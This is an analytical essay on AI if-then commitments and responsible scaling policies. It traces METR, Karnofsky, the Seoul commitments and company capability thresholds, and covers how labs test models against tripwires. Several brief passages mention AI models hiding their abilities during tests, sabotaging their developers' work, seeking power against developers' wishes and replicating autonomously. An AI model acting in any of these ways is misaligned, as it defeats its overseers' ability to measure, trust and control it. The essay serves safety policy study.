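Its thresholds differed from METR's limits in another way, because they were levels of risk. A little notation makes the difference clear. Let R(c, s) be the risk from a model with capability c under safeguards s, and let r be the most risk that a developer is willing to accept. With today's safeguards, s₀, some level of capability brings the risk up to the maximum:

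R(c, s₀) = r.

Beyond that point the developer needs stronger safeguards, s₁, such that R(c, s₁) ≤ r. METR's definition concerns the highest c that s₀ can support. The British government recommended both calculations: it defined thresholds by the risk under existing safeguards and told developers to assess the remaining risk after adding new ones. An if-then commitment names c and s₁ directly, without R or r.

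Leaving out the risk lets an outsider check whether a model has a named capability and whether a named safeguard exists without estimating the chance of a disaster. But whoever chose the capability and the safeguard had to make that estimate, at least roughly. If the estimate was wrong, a developer can keep its promise fully and still run too much risk, which is why the British government wanted a second assessment. Karnofsky instead addressed the problem by defining the safeguards by their results. In his example, a determined person must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice.

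The government gave cyberattacks and fraud as examples of risks that might call for a threshold. Fraud is an awkward choice for a conditional promise, and Karnofsky later used it as his example of a poor fit.

Anthropic welcomed the British proposal in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and said it would like every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. It described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its own policy.

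### Where the name came from

The phrase "if-then commitments" appeared in print the same month, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023) by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. The paper argued that AI companies and governments were badly unprepared for autonomous AI. It called on major AI companies to promptly lay out if-then commitments, defined as "specific safety measures they will take if specific red-line capabilities are found". The 24 signatories included leading AI researchers from North America, Europe, Israel and China, as well as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

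This definition contains a condition and a response, and Bengio and colleagues added that the commitments should be detailed and open to independent scrutiny. The definition does not include delay. Instead, they wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to pause it until adequate protections were ready. In METR's policy and later in Karnofsky's sentence, the company itself promises to wait.

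Bengio and colleagues also had a more modest purpose in mind for company policies than METR, which saw them as practice for regulation. In their October 2023 paper, the policies are a stopgap "to bridge the time until regulations are in place". On that view, a company's promise could expire when the law arrives, and nobody would need to learn anything from it in the meantime.

The group published a revised version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), in *Science* on 20 May 2024. It kept the passage on if-then commitments and added that regulators should draw on the best company commitments, among other things, when setting standards for every developer. This brought the paper closer to METR's view.

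The larger addition extended conditional rules to government policy. Bengio and colleagues wanted policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would apply if AI advanced quickly and relax if progress slowed. As with responsible scaling policies, people who disagree about how soon AI will reach a milestone can support the same rule. An automatic rule also saves a legislature from debating its response during a crisis. But it needs a milestone that officials can measure, and the paper proposes no particular test.

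Because tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous capability, Bengio and colleagues asked for a large safety margin in any decision that relies on a model being below a red line. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof by presenting safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and medical devices already work this way.

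Requiring a safety case is in tension with a simple if-then commitment. Under an if-then commitment, a developer may continue until something shows that the condition is true, whereas a safety case requirement bars it from proceeding until it has argued that doing so is safe. Bengio and colleagues recommended both, with company commitments filling the gap until regulation was complete. The two approaches are most compatible if developers have to argue that a model lacks the dangerous capability, rather than assume it does whenever tests find nothing.

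Karnofsky writes in his September 2024 paper that the term if-then commitments "is due to this paper", with a link to another paper in place of a title. He most likely means the paper by Bengio and colleagues, which used the exact phrase eleven months earlier. He does not specify which version he meant, but the phrase is in both.

The idea and the name have different histories. METR credited Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, with much of the intellectual content of responsible scaling policies, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, used "if-then commitments" and "responsible scaling policies" as names for the same approach, and credited METR, Christiano, Karnofsky and the British government with pioneering it.

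METR eventually used the newer name too. Its policy director, Painter (2025), gave a talk titled *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, about the thresholds that should trigger stronger protection of AI systems. The phrase does not presuppose scaling, so it suits governments as well as developers.

### The Seoul commitments

The day after the *Science* paper appeared, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit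 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by February 2025.

Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. AGORA's copy of the commitments (2024) shows eight numbered clauses under three headings: managing risks, accountability and transparency. Under these clauses the companies promise to do the following:

- **I.** Assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
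- **II.** Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model is to breaching them. They should explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and take input from trusted actors, including their home governments as appropriate.
- **III.** Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights.
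- **IV.** Set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. They will proceed only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below it, and in the extreme they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- **V.** Keep investing in their ability to carry out the first four clauses, and contribute to best practice and international standards.
- **VI.** Keep to the first five clauses, with internal roles and enough resources for the work.
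- **VII.** Tell the public how they are implementing all this, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the details with trusted actors.
- **VIII.** Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Clauses I to IV cover the test, the condition, the safeguards and the delay. Under clause IV, a company that cannot get the risk below its threshold promises not to build the model. Sixteen companies on three continents had thus accepted the principle that Anthropic had adopted alone eight months earlier.

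Clause IV depends on the threshold in clause II, however, and each company sets its own. A definition at the end of the text lets companies base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the deployment setting, or other factors. Suppose that a model could help a novice make a bioweapon, but the developer believes its monitoring would catch anyone who tried. The model has crossed a threshold based on capability, so the developer must show that the required safeguards are in place. But it may not have crossed a threshold based on remaining risk, because the developer's risk estimate already accounts for the monitoring. Outsiders then have to judge the quality of the monitoring before they can say whether the model has crossed the threshold.

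The text does say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it names no dangerous capability, minimum test or required safeguard. A company could comply with clause VIII by disclosing that outsiders take no part. Companies may also change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons. These loose terms probably helped sixteen very different companies to agree, but the frameworks that followed were also loose. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks and found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would do.

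### Karnofsky's account in 2024

When Karnofsky wrote his September 2024 paper, three detailed company frameworks and the Seoul promises already existed. He wanted to explain if-then commitments to people new to them, and he thought an example of his own would be clearer than a corporate policy, which also serves commercial and legal purposes. Most of the paper therefore follows a single commitment, about a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon.

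He describes the risk and explains why refusals and secret weights may not contain it. He then states the tripwire and the commitment, compares them with the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and describes the likely benefits. After that, he turns to three practical questions: how to tell whether a model is near the tripwire, what safeguards would be sufficient, and how to ensure that a developer keeps its commitment. He left the choice of other tripwires to the paper he published that December.

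A section on open models, whose developers publish the weights, deals with a problem that METR's post left aside. Since users can remove any restrictions on these models, the "then" part of a commitment may have to be a ban on publication. Karnofsky hesitated to recommend this in general, because open models bring large benefits, and some dangers might justify better security for a private model but not the loss of an open one. He hoped that asking which capabilities would make publication too dangerous would be more productive than arguing about whether open models are good or bad.

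He listed many limitations of if-then commitments. He described the work on them as experimenting and prototyping, and warned that current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Capabilities also become cheaper to produce over time, so more developers will reach them, and those developers are less likely to have made commitments. But he observed that many dangers call for similar safeguards, so a company that secures its model weights because it fears bioweapons will also be better protected against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

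Karnofsky also sketched a timetable in which companies, governments and civil society groups might publish more voluntary commitments over one to two years. After that, formal industry standards and outside audits would start to receive more emphasis. He imagined that regulators might have proven practices to build on in about two years at the earliest. Governments acted sooner, with the European Union publishing its code of practice and California enacting SB 53 in 2025. It is doubtful that developers had by then tested their practices as thoroughly as he wanted, since their frameworks were still vague that December.

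Karnofsky states that he worked with METR in 2023 to define responsible scaling policies and argue for them publicly, and that he had since focused on privately encouraging companies to adopt such commitments. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He thanks, among others, staff of METR, Open Philanthropy, the UK AI Safety Institute and all three companies whose policies he compares.

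His account of what the companies promised is easy to check, because he quotes their documents at length and gives page numbers. There is more reason for caution about the benefits he claims, such as the hope that companies will compete to build better safeguards, because the paper offers little evidence for them beyond the companies' own statements. On the most important policy question, he goes against the companies' interests, concluding that governments should regulate AI developers more strictly than the developers would regulate themselves.

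### From the five parts of 2023 to the parts of 2024

Most of Karnofsky's framework was already in METR's post under other names. His biggest change was to the condition that triggers a commitment. METR had asked which observations would mean that scaling was unsafe, while Karnofsky's tripwire is a capability that the model either has or lacks, whether or not anyone has observed it. This gives test designers a clear target and lets several developers share a tripwire even if they test for it differently.

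The largest omission is a rule for changing the commitment. Karnofsky's section on enforcement covers whether developers run the tests properly, interpret them reasonably and put the safeguards in place, but not how they may revise the commitment, whereas METR wanted developers to explain how they would avoid rushed or opaque revisions. By April 2026 Anthropic had revised its policy at least four times. A commitment is much weaker if the company can rewrite a condition just before a model meets it, even if each version reads well on its own.

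| METR, 2023 | Karnofsky, 2024 | Much the same under a new name | New in 2024 | Less attention in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Tripwire capability | A danger point that a developer must not pass unprepared | The trigger is a capability, separate from the observations that reveal it | Self-replicating AI; capabilities for which no safeguards exist |
| Protections | Risk mitigations | Restrictions on use, and security for model weights | Discussion of open models; published guidelines on weight security as a reference point | Assurance that the model's own aims are safe; society's ability to contain a dangerous model |
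| Evaluation | Operationalizing the tripwire | Tests that give warning before the danger arrives | A range of tests, from an ideal experiment to simple question sets | How often to test, which appears only in quotations from company policies |
| Response | Delay to deployment or development | Pausing until the safeguards are ready | The delay is part of the short standard statement | An indefinite pause; the duty to admit that scaling is no longer safe, now in a note |
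| Accountability | Enforcement and accountability | Internal oversight and outside audits | A rough timetable towards regulation, with roles for safety institutes, experts and policymakers | Safeguards against rushed or opaque changes to the policy |

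## The condition: which capability counts as a tripwire

An if-then commitment has no effect until someone specifies the capability that triggers it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first to do so in any detail. Karnofsky pointed out in his December 2024 paper that none of them had explained how it chose its thresholds. He did not fault them for this, since thorough research might have taken years while models kept improving. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a threshold is wrong if they don't know why the company chose it.

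Karnofsky proposed five criteria for a good tripwire and six candidates that might meet them. He called the result a sketch and warned that further analysis might undermine any of the six or turn up better ones.

### Five criteria

A capability makes a good tripwire, on his account, if it meets these conditions:

1. Someone can describe a plausible way for it to cause harm. A model with the capability, widely deployed without special safeguards, would put society at more risk than it already faces.
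2. The safeguards could be difficult to build.
3. Without those safeguards, the possible damage is very high.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of limit evaluations, the hardest tests of the capability that anyone could run in practice.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

Karnofsky requires the safeguards to be difficult because, he argues, a developer should adopt a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as a risk looks at all plausible, with no need for a conditional promise. His examples of difficult safeguards include preventing misuse, securing the weights, and making sure that a model isn't seeking power against its developer's wishes.

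On damage, he looked for threats with either a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He put no numbers on "nontrivial" and "substantial". If they meant 1 per cent and 10 per cent, the expected loss would be at least $1 billion in either case, and a developer who cared only about expected loss would treat the two alike. If "nontrivial" meant 0.1 per cent, the expected loss from the larger catastrophe could be as low as $100 million.

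Others set the threshold elsewhere. In a template for company policies, METR suggests counting risks that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did an estimated $10 billion of damage, which meets METR's definition, is right on the edge of Karnofsky's lower level, and is far below OpenAI's dollar figure. The COVID-19 pandemic exceeds all of these levels, with an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024.

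To judge which capabilities might emerge soon, Karnofsky mostly considered abilities that some people already have. He imagined an AI that works through a computer, like a remote employee, and asked what would happen if many users could each have a copy of a particular kind of expert. When one capability would probably give warning of several others, he listed only that one.

He developed the list in conversations with company staff, the American and British AI safety institutes and outside specialists. He and his collaborators also roughly estimated the damage from each threat, with and without strict safeguards. He did not publish those estimates, and he acknowledged that nobody had yet produced an in-depth public report on any of the threats. Readers can check his reasoning, which they could not do with the company thresholds, but they have to take his estimates on trust.

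### Six candidates

The six candidates fall into four areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and AI research and development (R&D).

| Candidate | What the model could do | Possible damage, in Karnofsky's view |
|---|---|---|
| Basic weapons production | Advise a non-expert as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Plausibly trillions of dollars, by comparison with COVID-19 |
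| Advanced weapons development | Raise several moderately resourced state programmes to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | Possibly much worse than a natural pandemic |
| General cyber operations | Raise a moderately resourced state's remote operations to the level of the top intelligence services | Hard to estimate; a weaker case than some others |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | Dramatically speed up the discovery of new, high-value flaws and ways to exploit them | Plausibly tens of billions of dollars a year; also a weaker case |
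| Persuasion | Dramatically increase the effect that professional persuaders get for each dollar | Hard to quantify; includes damage to elections |
| AI R&D | Do all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up progress compared with 2022–2024 | Speculative, but with extreme stakes |

The two weapons tripwires require the same kinds of safeguard at different strengths. If a model could help an amateur build a weapon, the developer has to stop amateurs from breaking the model's restrictions or stealing its weights. If it could help a government's weapons programme, the safeguards would also have to withstand that government's hackers.

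It is harder to say what the "then" should be for the other candidates. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so Karnofsky suggests intensively assessing both uses before wide release. If the main companies forbid political persuasion, things might get worse, because only people willing to break the rules or steal a model would use it. The best response may be to let everyone use it, but that could make it easier to turn money into political power.

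AI R&D is on the list because automated research could bring on all the other dangers quickly. Karnofsky estimated that each leading company had at most a few hundred people on its top research teams, while AI able to replace them could add the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of researchers or more. A lead of a few months might then become an enormous advantage, which would encourage companies and countries to race.

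His insistence on a clear test also affected what went on the list. He chose professional persuasion partly because researchers already had estimates of what it costs to change a vote, which gave them something to compare AI with. He mentions other worries about manipulation but leaves them out, noting that few people had plans for testing them. A list drawn up this way will favour dangers that are easy to measure, which are not necessarily the largest.

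### The biological threshold in company policies

The basic weapons tripwire is the easiest to make precise, because Karnofsky suggested figures for it in the notes to his September 2024 paper. The person receiving the advice has a college education but no deep expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial chance" of success might mean more than 10 per cent. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic, and he later described such figures as examples that others could adjust to their own tolerance for risk.

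He also quoted the first company thresholds for the same danger, none of which included a figure. Anthropic's condition in 2023 was that access to a model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people could already learn from sources such as search engines and textbooks. OpenAI's "High" level in 2023 referred to "meaningfully improved assistance that enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. OpenAI considered an introductory university biology course enough to count as basic training. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold was a model capable of "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats", in a way that could increase that person's ability to cause severe harm compared with other means.

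Anthropic has since changed its wording more than once. By October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the test was whether a model could "meaningfully assist" someone. The version that took effect in July 2026 covers systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This wording describes the people in more detail than the 2023 wording did, but "significantly" is no more exact than "substantially".

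OpenAI made a more useful change in 2025. A model now meets its High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means that the help must let novices do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date specifies what to compare the model with, which Anthropic's 2023 phrase "today's baseline" did not quite do.

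The baseline date matters because models improve in steps. Suppose each of four successive models raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points. A developer that compares each model with its predecessor never sees a gain of more than two points, while a comparison with 2021 shows a gain of eight. But a fixed date becomes outdated. If other developers' models already offer the same help, a new model still crosses the threshold even though holding it back would prevent little harm.

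Anthropic's separate threshold for new kinds of weapon is more precise. It applies if a well-resourced team could use a model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. According to Anthropic's notes, such a team might have, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. The notes estimate that there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists and set the level of harm at that of COVID-19 or worse. The comparison is with, for example, a world that has no AI models better than those of 2023. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to track the danger better (Anthropic, 2026).

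### An invented example: 4 per cent and 9 per cent

A hypothetical experiment shows how much depends on the tripwire's wording. A thousand science graduates who have taken a biology course but never worked with dangerous germs each get $50,000 and six months to produce and release a known biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Half of them have only the textbooks, search engines and other tools of 2021, and 4 per cent succeed. The other half also have a new AI model without safeguards, and 9 per cent succeed. Nobody could run this experiment, but assuming both rates are known, the only question is whether the model has crossed the tripwire.

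The success rate with the model is 9 per cent, which is a gain of five percentage points and 2.25 times the previous rate. These three descriptions of the result are all correct, but each suggests a different answer.

| Wording | What matters | Has the model crossed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2024, with his example figure | A success rate above 10 per cent with the model | No, because 9 per cent is below the line |
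| OpenAI, 2023 (High) | Whether the help enables "anyone" with basic training | No, if taken literally, because 91 in 100 still fail |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A substantial increase in risk over search engines and textbooks | Yes, on the most natural reading, because the chance of success more than doubles |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Whether the model is "significantly enabling" a non-expert | Undecided; the novices' ability has increased, but the wording doesn't settle whether five points is significant |
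| OpenAI, 2025 (High) | Whether the model gives novices "meaningful" extra help that enables them to succeed | Undecided; the extra help is real, but most novices still fail |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Whether the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | Undecided; the threshold gives neither a success rate nor a baseline |

Reasonable people could dispute some of these verdicts. Someone at Anthropic in 2023 might have said that a change from 4 to 9 per cent is small in absolute terms, or that total risk also includes attackers the model doesn't help. OpenAI's current wording can also be read in several ways. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 changes, ailabwatch found it unclear what capability the High biological threshold was about.

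Karnofsky's example figure gives the clearest answer, but that answer can be a bad one. If the rates had been 9 per cent without the model and 11 per cent with it, his 10 per cent line would be crossed even though the model helped less. He partly deals with this in his description of the ideal experiment, which would test whether people with the model succeed reasonably often and whether they do better than people without it. A rule based on both tests would need a second threshold for the size of the gain.

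A threshold of 10 per cent may also be too high. Karnofsky cites an estimate from congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. If a million graduates were like those in the example, raising their success rate from 4 to 9 per cent would add 50,000 people who could carry out an attack. The comparison is rough, since assembling a virus is a different task from making and releasing a weapon. Very few of these people would ever want to try. Still, a model could more than double the number of capable people while keeping novices' success rate below 10 per cent.

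A company could remove the ambiguity with a rule such as "more than 10 per cent, or three points above the 2021 rate". The model in the example would then have crossed the line. But nobody can measure the true rates, so people would instead argue about whether some safer, easier test is a good enough substitute. Anthropic now admits that it can't say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as one.

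Experience so far suggests that the difficulty is real. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the 2026 rewrite, reports that Anthropic's review of its earlier policy found that it had not produced agreement on how risky particular models were, with biology especially unclear. It also reports that Karnofsky argued for the rewrite and now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. His change of mind is some evidence of this difficulty because he had written the most specific public tripwires available, though his reasons concerned competition between companies as well as the wording of thresholds.

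### When the condition is a rate of progress

Thresholds for AI R&D have moved furthest from simply describing something a model can do. In October 2024 Anthropic's threshold was a model that could independently carry out complex AI research tasks that normally need human expertise. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed the lower level, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like.

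The rewritten policy of that month described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant doubling the rate of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The difference is large. Suppose that in a normal year computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would increase it 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity won't necessarily achieve that, since experiments also take time and computing power.

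In the July 2026 wording, Anthropic's threshold is met in either of two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. OpenAI set a higher bar for its "Critical" level of self-improvement, which requires either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose progress ran at two and a half times the normal rate because of AI could meet Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed requirement.

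The word "expect" became important in November 2026, when Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had determined that it met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing's explanation that the determination rested on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days before the filing, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, had concluded that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This differs slightly from the threshold's comparison, which is with progress without significant AI help. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a technical report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider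 to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

Zinner is right that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where a company's research is heading. Karnofsky's own candidate tripwire already allowed for a dramatic acceleration "by any mechanism", though this will confuse someone who thinks of a tripwire as a property of a model. Including expected progress gives a developer more time to prepare. It also brings back a weakness of OpenAI's 2018 Charter, whose example of a trigger was a forecast that no test could settle. In this case the forecast made the company stricter with itself, but another company could use an optimistic forecast to conclude that it need not act yet.

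Even a threshold about a particular model can depend on what the developer cannot rule out. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes a model that, with software tools, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-defended critical systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI could act on that doubt without deciding how many systems count as "many".

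### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All the thresholds so far concern what AI can do or how fast it is improving. Under the Seoul commitments, companies are instead meant to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They may express these as capabilities, but whether a model crosses a threshold defined by risk also depends on who might misuse it, what damage they would do and how well the safeguards work.

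The invented example can show the difference. Let N be the number of novices who attempt an attack each year, q₀ and q₁ their chances of success without and with the model, D the damage from a successful attack, and m the share of attackers whom the safeguards prevent from getting any help. Assume that the model doesn't change how many people try. The extra damage to expect each year because of the model is

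N × (1 − m) × (q₁ − q₀) × D.

With two attempts a year and damage of $50 billion from each success, the model adds 2 × 0.05 × 50, or $5 billion, of damage a year without safeguards. If safeguards stop nine attackers in ten, it adds $0.5 billion. A developer with a limit of $1 billion a year would therefore have to add the safeguards before release. If the developer instead expects one attempt every five years, the extra damage is $0.5 billion a year even without safeguards, so the model stays under the limit.

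The model is the same in every case, so a capability threshold would give the same answer each time. Someone still has to judge where to draw the line and whether the required safeguards are good enough. With a risk threshold, the developer also has to estimate N, m and D, usually when it has a finished model and wants to sell it. A small, defensible change in one estimate can change the result. Karnofsky's method uses similar estimates, but to choose the tripwire, ideally before any developer has a model close to it.

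Early estimates can go out of date, though. Karnofsky notes that the danger from weapons advice depends on society's defences as well as on AI. If synthetic DNA companies screened their customers more strictly, for example, novices might fail however good the advice. A developer that kept to the old capability threshold would then keep safeguards it no longer needed. If attacks became more common, the threshold might be too lenient. A developer that uses a risk threshold can account for these changes without rewriting its policy, but only if it estimates them honestly.

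Company policies have mixed the two approaches. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave each model a risk score before and after safeguards, and allowed deployment only if the second score was "medium" or lower. Its 2025 framework bases the threshold on capability and leaves the judgement about risk to the "then" part, which requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a threshold for AI systems that might sabotage their developers' work. That threshold depends on a system's abilities, how much people rely on it, and what sensitive assets it can reach, so the same model could cross it at one company but not at another that uses the model less.

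### Risks that do not fit

Some serious dangers make poor tripwires. Karnofsky's doubts about fraud extend to harm that builds up through many relatively small incidents, which may be easier to deal with by noticing a trend and reacting to it. Such harm can add up to as much damage as a catastrophe. A million thefts of $20,000 each would cost $20 billion, double the lower of his two damage levels, but people can respond after the first thousand thefts.

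OpenAI turned this difference into a formal rule in 2025. For OpenAI to track a capability closely, the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The first three conditions are close to Karnofsky's. OpenAI does not ask whether safeguards would be hard to build, but unlike him it separately requires that the harm be felt at once or be impossible to put right.

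OpenAI removed persuasion, one of its original categories, in 2025, arguing that the risks did not fit its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi was not convinced, and pointed out that the Critical level in the first version had described content able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. He has a point, because a slow harm can also be permanent. If AI gradually changed how people vote, the first few incidents might not be visible, and an election is difficult to undo.

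Karnofsky's own list is not entirely consistent here. He kept persuasion as a candidate, and the damage he feared from software vulnerabilities might come from many attacks in a year, none catastrophic alone. He would answer that defenders might not catch up quickly enough to prevent the damage. That is plausible for software flaws, but it depends on how fast people can repair them, which he does not estimate.

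OpenAI also keeps a second list of dangers that it is studying but not yet tracking. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, models that hide their abilities during tests, and autonomous replication, which METR used as one of its main examples in 2023. OpenAI considers these too poorly understood to measure rigorously, or dangerous mainly because they could weaken its safeguards against other risks. It proposes to respond to autonomous replication by moving it to the tracked list. For now, OpenAI has not set a level of autonomous replication at which it would have to stop.

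## Testing how close a model is to a tripwire

A developer that has named a dangerous capability has to find out how close its model is to having it. For the basic weapons tripwire, the direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they can make a weapon. Nobody can do that, so developers use substitutes, and the dispute over testing is mostly about how much developers can learn from them.

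### From the ideal experiment to the question set

In September 2024 Karnofsky listed the options for testing, from the most informative to the most practical. The most informative is the ideal experiment, which compares people who have the AI model with people who don't, like the hypothetical trial of a thousand science graduates.

In a less direct test, people attempt safe laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of making the weapon. For example, they might work with a pathogen that can't spread between people but is about as hard to handle as one that can. These trials are feasible but expensive and slow.

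Another option is to have a human expert stand in for a future model. Some novices can message the expert while they work, and others can't. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, though it doesn't measure any existing model. It also tests the theory behind the tripwire, because if the expert's messages barely help novices, there is less reason to fear the same advice from a model. Researchers can then turn the transcripts into inexpensive tests. For example, they might give a model a participant's photograph of an experiment in progress and see whether it diagnoses the problem as well as the expert did.

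The simplest tests are sets of chemistry and biology questions, which a computer can run and mark quickly. Most tests in 2024 were about this simple. For its Claude 3 models, Anthropic combined multiple-choice questions with a trial in which people answered harmful biology questions with or without the model. It deliberately set low thresholds, so that reaching them would lead to discussions with experts and a close reading of transcripts. People using the model without safeguards were slightly more accurate and took less time, but the model stayed under the thresholds. The new model did worse than its predecessor on some experimental questions about biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testers had not brought out the model's full abilities.

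### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon must be able to answer questions about how weapons are made, so a model that can't answer them is probably far from the tripwire. But answering questions is much easier than guiding a novice, so a model that answers them all may still be unable to guide one.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model has the tripwire capability. The table uses invented figures to show how the result of one test should change that estimate, and how lopsided the evidence is.

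| Test | Chance of passing with the capability | Chance of passing without it | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 95% | 60% | 1.4% | 15% |
| The same set, once nearly every model passes | 99% | 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Hard laboratory trial | 95% | 5% | 0.6% | 68% |

Failing the question set cuts the estimate to about a seventh, while passing it raises the estimate by only half. When nearly every model passes, a pass barely changes the estimate. The hard trial is the only one of the three that gives strong evidence of danger.

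Models have been outgrowing easy tests quickly. Open Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that one model had already matched or beaten people in two of the five categories of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts scored about 70 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7 per cent. Passing every test doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but its developer can no longer use those tests to argue that it is safe. Open Philanthropy therefore offered to pay for tests that could "rule in" a risk as well as rule it out, with tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

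Either result can also be misleading. A model may pass because it memorised similar questions during training, which is why test designers try to keep their questions off the public web. It may fail because the testers used it badly, so Karnofsky recommended giving skilled testers the time and resources to get the best performance they could from it. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI went further and promised to test versions of a model specially trained for the misuse in question, with no safeguards in place.

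### Limit evaluations

In his December 2024 paper, Karnofsky proposed pairing every tripwire with a limit evaluation, the hardest test someone could in principle run and use within about a year. He outlined one for each of his six candidate tripwires.

| Tripwire | Limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Basic weapons production | Amateurs use the model's advice to complete a safe laboratory task as hard as making a weapon |
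| Advanced weapons development | People with the skills of a second-tier state programme attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts |
| General cyber operations | Experts typical of a moderately resourced state programme use the model to attempt top-tier attacks on partners who have agreed to it |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | Specialists use the model, and evaluators see whether they find and exploit flaws much faster |
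| Persuasion | Professional persuaders design a campaign around the model, and evaluators compare the cost per changed vote with that of traditional methods |
| AI R&D | The model attempts tasks from the daily work of AI researchers, and the developer also watches for faster progress overall |

Karnofsky found a precedent in the Nth Country Experiment. To learn how easily nuclear weapons might spread, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged new physics PhDs to design one with basic support and no access to secret information.

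Doing well on a limit evaluation doesn't prove that a model has the tripwire capability, because helping people in a controlled test is different from increasing danger in the world. But no practical test would remain to settle the question. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly. This keeps developers from delaying action by always asking for one more study.

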